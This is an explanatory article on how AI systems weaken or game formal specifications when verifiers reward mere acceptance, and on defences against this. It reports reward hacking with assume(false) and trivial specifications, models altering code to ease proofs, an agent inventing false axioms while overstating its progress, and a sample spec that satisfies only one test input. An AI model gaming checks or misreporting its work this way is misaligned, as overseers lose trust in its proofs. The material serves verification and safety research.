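> Dafny has checked a proof that `Transfer` moves exactly the requested amount if the paying account holds enough, and otherwise changes nothing, for any list of balances and any two different accounts in it. The proof covers the Dafny source code and contains no unproved assumptions, but it depends on Dafny's verifier being correct, and the running program also depends on the compiler. The proof does not cover the website, which must itself reject a transfer from an account to itself. An AI system wrote the specification. A reviewer restated every clause in English and tried five wrong results for one transfer of 30, all of which the specification rejected. The reviewer tried no wrong results for an overdrawn account.

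## Keeping AI systems from writing empty specifications

When a verifier rejects a program, the easiest way to get it accepted is often to weaken the specification, since deleting one line may be enough. A system that stops at the first acceptance, or that developers reward for acceptance during training, therefore tends to write weak specifications, even if nobody intends it.

### A repair loop that deletes what it cannot prove

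Suppose that a repair loop follows a simple rule: delete any condition that Dafny cannot prove, then verify again. It starts from this version of `Largest`, in which the comparison `a[i] < m` is the wrong way round:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
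    invariant m in a
  {
    if a[i] < m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The method should return the largest element of a list, but it returns the smallest. Dafny can prove that the result, `m`, occurs in the list, but it can't prove the second `ensures` line, which requires that no element exceed `m`. The repair loop deletes that line, Dafny accepts what remains, and the repair loop reports the program as verified with the bug still in it. It would have deleted the line even if the code were correct, because the `while` loop also lacks the invariant needed to prove it.

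AutoSpec, a tool that writes specifications for C programs, deletes conditions in a similar way. *Enhancing LLM-based Specification Generation via Program Slicing and Logical Deletion* (2025) describes a function that counts x down from c and should return c. AutoSpec checked the loop invariants before it had written the precondition that c is at least 0. The verifier could not yet prove that x stays at or above 0, so AutoSpec deleted that invariant. The postcondition then failed because its proof needed the invariant. The failure was visible only because an assertion in the program depended on the postcondition.

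Deletion is safe if limited to invariants. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes a system that removes invariants Dafny cannot prove and then checks whether the postcondition still follows. If not, the system restores the deleted lines and tries something else.

Some loops must be able to change the specification, because the AI system that wrote it may have made a mistake. Wang, Sun and colleagues' system for C can revise the specification alone or together with the code. They warn that such revisions can weaken a specification step by step until it no longer describes the intended behaviour. They therefore count a program as a success only if the proof succeeds and a separate check finds that the specification still contains something specific to the task. By that standard, their system solved 44.5% of one set of exercises, compared with 5.5% for a simpler system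 that had a single attempt.

### What models learn when acceptance is the reward

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the score depends only on whether the verifier accepts the answer, weak specifications can score as high as strong ones.

In an early demonstration, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (*AlphaVerus*, 2024) had a Llama model translate Dafny programs into Verus and used the accepted translations as examples for the next round, without adjusting the model itself. In a trial on 100 programs, they removed their filters. One translation contained `assume(false)`, which bypasses the proof, and within a few rounds the model was using it everywhere. When the researchers blocked that statement, the model produced trivial specifications and programs that relied on a setting that permits infinite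 loops.

The full system has three filters. A text search finds known bypasses and trivial preconditions, and a language model compares each translation with its source. Another model then tries to satisfy the specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts the program, the system discards the translation. This last filter takes 32 attempts per specification, but it needs no test cases. From 562 programs, the system kept 247 translations, and it collected 579 trivial programs that had passed the verifier.

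*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in reinforcement learning. Its models had to add specifications to Dafny code. When the reward depended only on valid syntax and acceptance by the verifier, the share of programs that verified rose during training, while the share of specifications at least as strong as a reference kept falling. The models had learned to leave out clauses they could not verify, much as the deletion rule above does.

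Forbidding changes to the specification does not help if the specification is already weak. For an MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 618 tasks that came with Dafny specifications. A program scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if the model had altered a precondition or postcondition. On 265 other tasks, the average score rose from 0.022 to 0.581, so between 53% and 58% of the programs verified after training.

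Tan then examined the answers to five of those tasks. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another required the result to equal the value of a helper function, so the model called the helper. Tan counts both as "specification hacking", although the second program is correct. It just shows little about the model's ability.

To remove tasks with weak specifications, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, and kept 1,149. Training on these tasks produced an average score of at most 0.247. Because the filter also removed easy tasks and Tan changed the answer format, the lower score cannot be used to determine how much of the earlier success came from weak specifications. Five tasks are also too few to estimate a rate.

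*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of ordinary code, reports that when about 1.2% of the examples in an earlier training stage showed cheating, reinforcement learning greatly amplified the cheating, which then carried over to other programming tasks. A few vacuous specifications in a training set might do similar harm, but none of these experiments tests that. Tan and Yan and colleagues trained models with at most 14 billion parameters, so their results are only indirect evidence about the largest current systems.

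### Rewarding strength as well as acceptance

Yan and colleagues added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. With P and Q for the model's precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ for the reference, Dafny has to prove two statements:

**For every x, P₀(x) implies P(x).**

**For every x that meets P₀ and every y, Q(x, y) implies Q₀(x, y).**

The new specification must cover at least the same inputs as the original and guarantee at least as much about the results. A postcondition that no result satisfies would meet the second requirement, but the code would then fail to verify.

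This reward stopped the decline in strength but slightly lowered the acceptance rate. On 300 harder programs, the largest model matched or exceeded the reference 7.7% of the time, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Training it took about 36 hours on 64 graphics processors. The method also needs a reference for every program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references for this study, and if a reference is weak, a weak specification can receive the full reward.

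Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use wrong results instead of a reference. For each training program, a language model proposes inputs, the program runs to produce the outputs, and the language model suggests wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept. The score has four parts:

| What the model's answer achieves | Points |
|---|---|
| It contains a Dafny program | 0.05 |
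| The program compiles | 0.15 |
| Dafny verifies it | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects wrong results | Up to 0.50, in proportion to the share rejected |

A vacuous specification would earn 0.50 under this scheme alone, more than the 0.20 for a precise one that compiled but failed to verify. The researchers therefore give no points for vacuous conditions such as `ensures true` or `requires false`.

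One example shows the advantage of partial credit. The function searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false:

| Origin of the specification | What it requires | Wrong results rejected, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | If the answer is true, the item is in the list | 2 |
| Model rewarded for matching the reference | The same, and if the first item matches, the answer is true | 5 |
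| Model rewarded for rejecting wrong results | The answer is true if and only if the item is in the list | 8 |

The specification in the middle row was already stronger than the reference, so further improvement would have earned that model nothing.

With eight attempts per program, Huang and colleagues' largest model verified 16.8% of 232 difficult programs after reinforcement learning, up from 11.2% before. Its specifications rejected 27.0% of wrong results, up from 21.4%, but still accepted most wrong results.

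Both halves of the reward are necessary. When the researchers trained a smaller model without the points for verification, its specifications rejected more wrong results (29.4% instead of 22.2%), but fewer of its programs verified than before the training. Creating 58,256 wrong results cost about $250, and training four models took roughly 3,160 GPU-hours.

The reward also treats whatever the program returns as correct, so if the program has a bug, the model scores highest by describing the bug exactly.

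### Fixing the specification and enforcing the rule

A team that uses an AI system but doesn't train it can finalize the specification first and reject any attempt that changes it. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes making the specification files read-only while agents write the code, then testing for vacuity before a person reviews the result.

Telling the agent to leave the specification alone may not be enough. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 1,178 unproved claims about curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses. The agent was not allowed to change the specification, invent axioms, or break the proofs of other modules. Software enforced only the first of these rules. That rule held for all 451 rounds of work, but the agent broke the other two.

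The agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library. An audit found that 11 proofs relied on invented axioms, ten of which were false for some inputs, and that five more proofs broke other modules. The invented axioms that the researchers could trace came from long sessions. In fresh sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 claims for $45, so it was capable of proving them without inventing axioms.

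The later version of the system, CryptoProver, runs eight automatic checks and ignores the agent's own report of success:

| Check | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Specification | Any change to the specification under proof |
| Axioms | Any new axiom |
| Other modules | Edits that stop another module from verifying |
| Open proofs | A claim of progress that leaves as many unproved statements as before |
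| Bypasses | Constructs that make Verus accept a claim without proof |
| Frozen files | Edits to the trusted library and other protected files |
| Tools | Changes to the checks or to the verifier's settings |
| History | Reading the original proof from old versions of the code |

CryptoProver fixes only the contracts of the functions that outside programs call and lets the agent write the specifications of internal helpers. Writing an empty helper specification does not help the agent, because the proof of the outer function relies on that specification and will fail. With Claude Fable 5, the system completed the library's internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for $467.

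That figure excludes the fixed contracts, which came from an earlier project in which three people spent five months verifying the library. Writing specifications by hand is slow even for simple programs. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to specify 50 beginner-level programs.

### When the AI system changes the program instead

Even when the specification is fixed, an AI system may alter the program to make the proof easier. This matters when the goal is to verify existing code. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, a model was supposed only to add invariants to a sorting-like loop that began with `b := a+1`. It changed that line to `b := a` and added the invariant that b lies between a and n. This invariant is easier to establish for the altered program, but the proof no longer applies to the original.

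DafnyPro blocks such changes in three steps:

1. Dafny's parser reads the model's answer and identifies the added annotations, such as invariants and assertions.
2. The system removes them.
3. It compares what is left with the original program and rejects the answer if they differ.

A plain ban on editing would not work, because annotations belong in many places and models often have to rewrite the whole file to add them. Using the parser is more reliable than searching the text. When Banerjee and colleagues applied their parser-based method to the benchmark DafnyBench, they repaired 70 of its 782 programs. Earlier text-based methods had damaged those 70 while stripping out annotations.

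With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DafnyPro verified 86% of DafnyBench, 16 percentage points more than the same model without DafnyPro's additions. The improvement came from pruning, proof hints and the repaired files, since a check that only rejects answers cannot raise the success rate. Banerjee and colleagues believe that altered programs inflated earlier results, but do not report how often models altered them.

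### When a fixed specification cannot be proved

A specification written before the code may be wrong, and an agent that cannot change it may waste its whole budget trying to prove the code meets it. CryptoProver therefore lets the agent report that an internal specification is false. The system accepts the report only with a machine-checked counterexample showing that the code and the specification disagree. Otherwise, it schedules another attempt with a larger budget.

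A team could apply the same rule to its main specification and send the counterexample to whoever approved the specification. That person can decide whether the code or the specification is wrong. But some specifications are true and too hard to prove, so they have no counterexample. The team may then have to accept a weaker specification, and it should state in its report what it gave up.

### Separate agents and withheld tests

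If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect all three. *SpecGuard* (2026) divides the work to find faulty programming tasks before a coding agent starts on them. One agent reads the task and the existing code, and writes an executable specification in Lean without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests into Lean. Lean then computes whether the specification passes them. This needs no proof search because the tests contain concrete values.

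Withholding the tests keeps their mistakes out of the specification, though somebody still has to settle any disagreement by consulting the task description.

A team can also hide tests from the agent that writes the code. Bursuc and colleagues did this in their benchmark because a model can easily design a program around the tests it sees. They ran the tests only after the proof had succeeded. Swamy and Lahiri suggest the same precaution for SPOTs. Hidden tests become less effective if the agent receives a report of every failure, since each report reveals part of a test. A team therefore needs some tests whose results never go back to the agent.

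*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about AI-written security software in the language Ada/SPARK, recommends reviving N-version programming, in which independent teams write the same program from the same standard. The method used to be too expensive for most projects, but AI agents make it cheap. Like AI reviewers, separate agents may still make the same mistakes. The paper leaves open how often independent versions share a fault, which AI agents also make cheap to measure.

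### Checks that a system can satisfy emptily

Any check that decides when a loop may stop becomes another condition for the system to satisfy. A loop that must pass Vempaty and colleagues' gate can add a reference to a predicate without constraining the result. A ban on `ensures true` leaves `ensures |r| >= 0`, and a SPOT that the agent can see invites a specification like this:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
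  ensures a == [3, 1, 2] ==> r == [1, 2, 3]
{ r := if a == [3, 1, 2] then [1, 2, 3] else []; }
```

The specification proves the expected result for [3, 1, 2] and leaves every other list unconstrained.

Huang and colleagues' reward combines checks that penalise opposite faults, which helps. But the specification above would still pass such checks if they only tried wrong results for the list [3, 1, 2], so the inputs need to vary too.

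A team should also withhold at least one check from the agents and run it only at the end, such as testing whether the specification rejects a set of wrong results that no agent has seen. If the specification fails, the team can repair it but will need new wrong results to test the repair.
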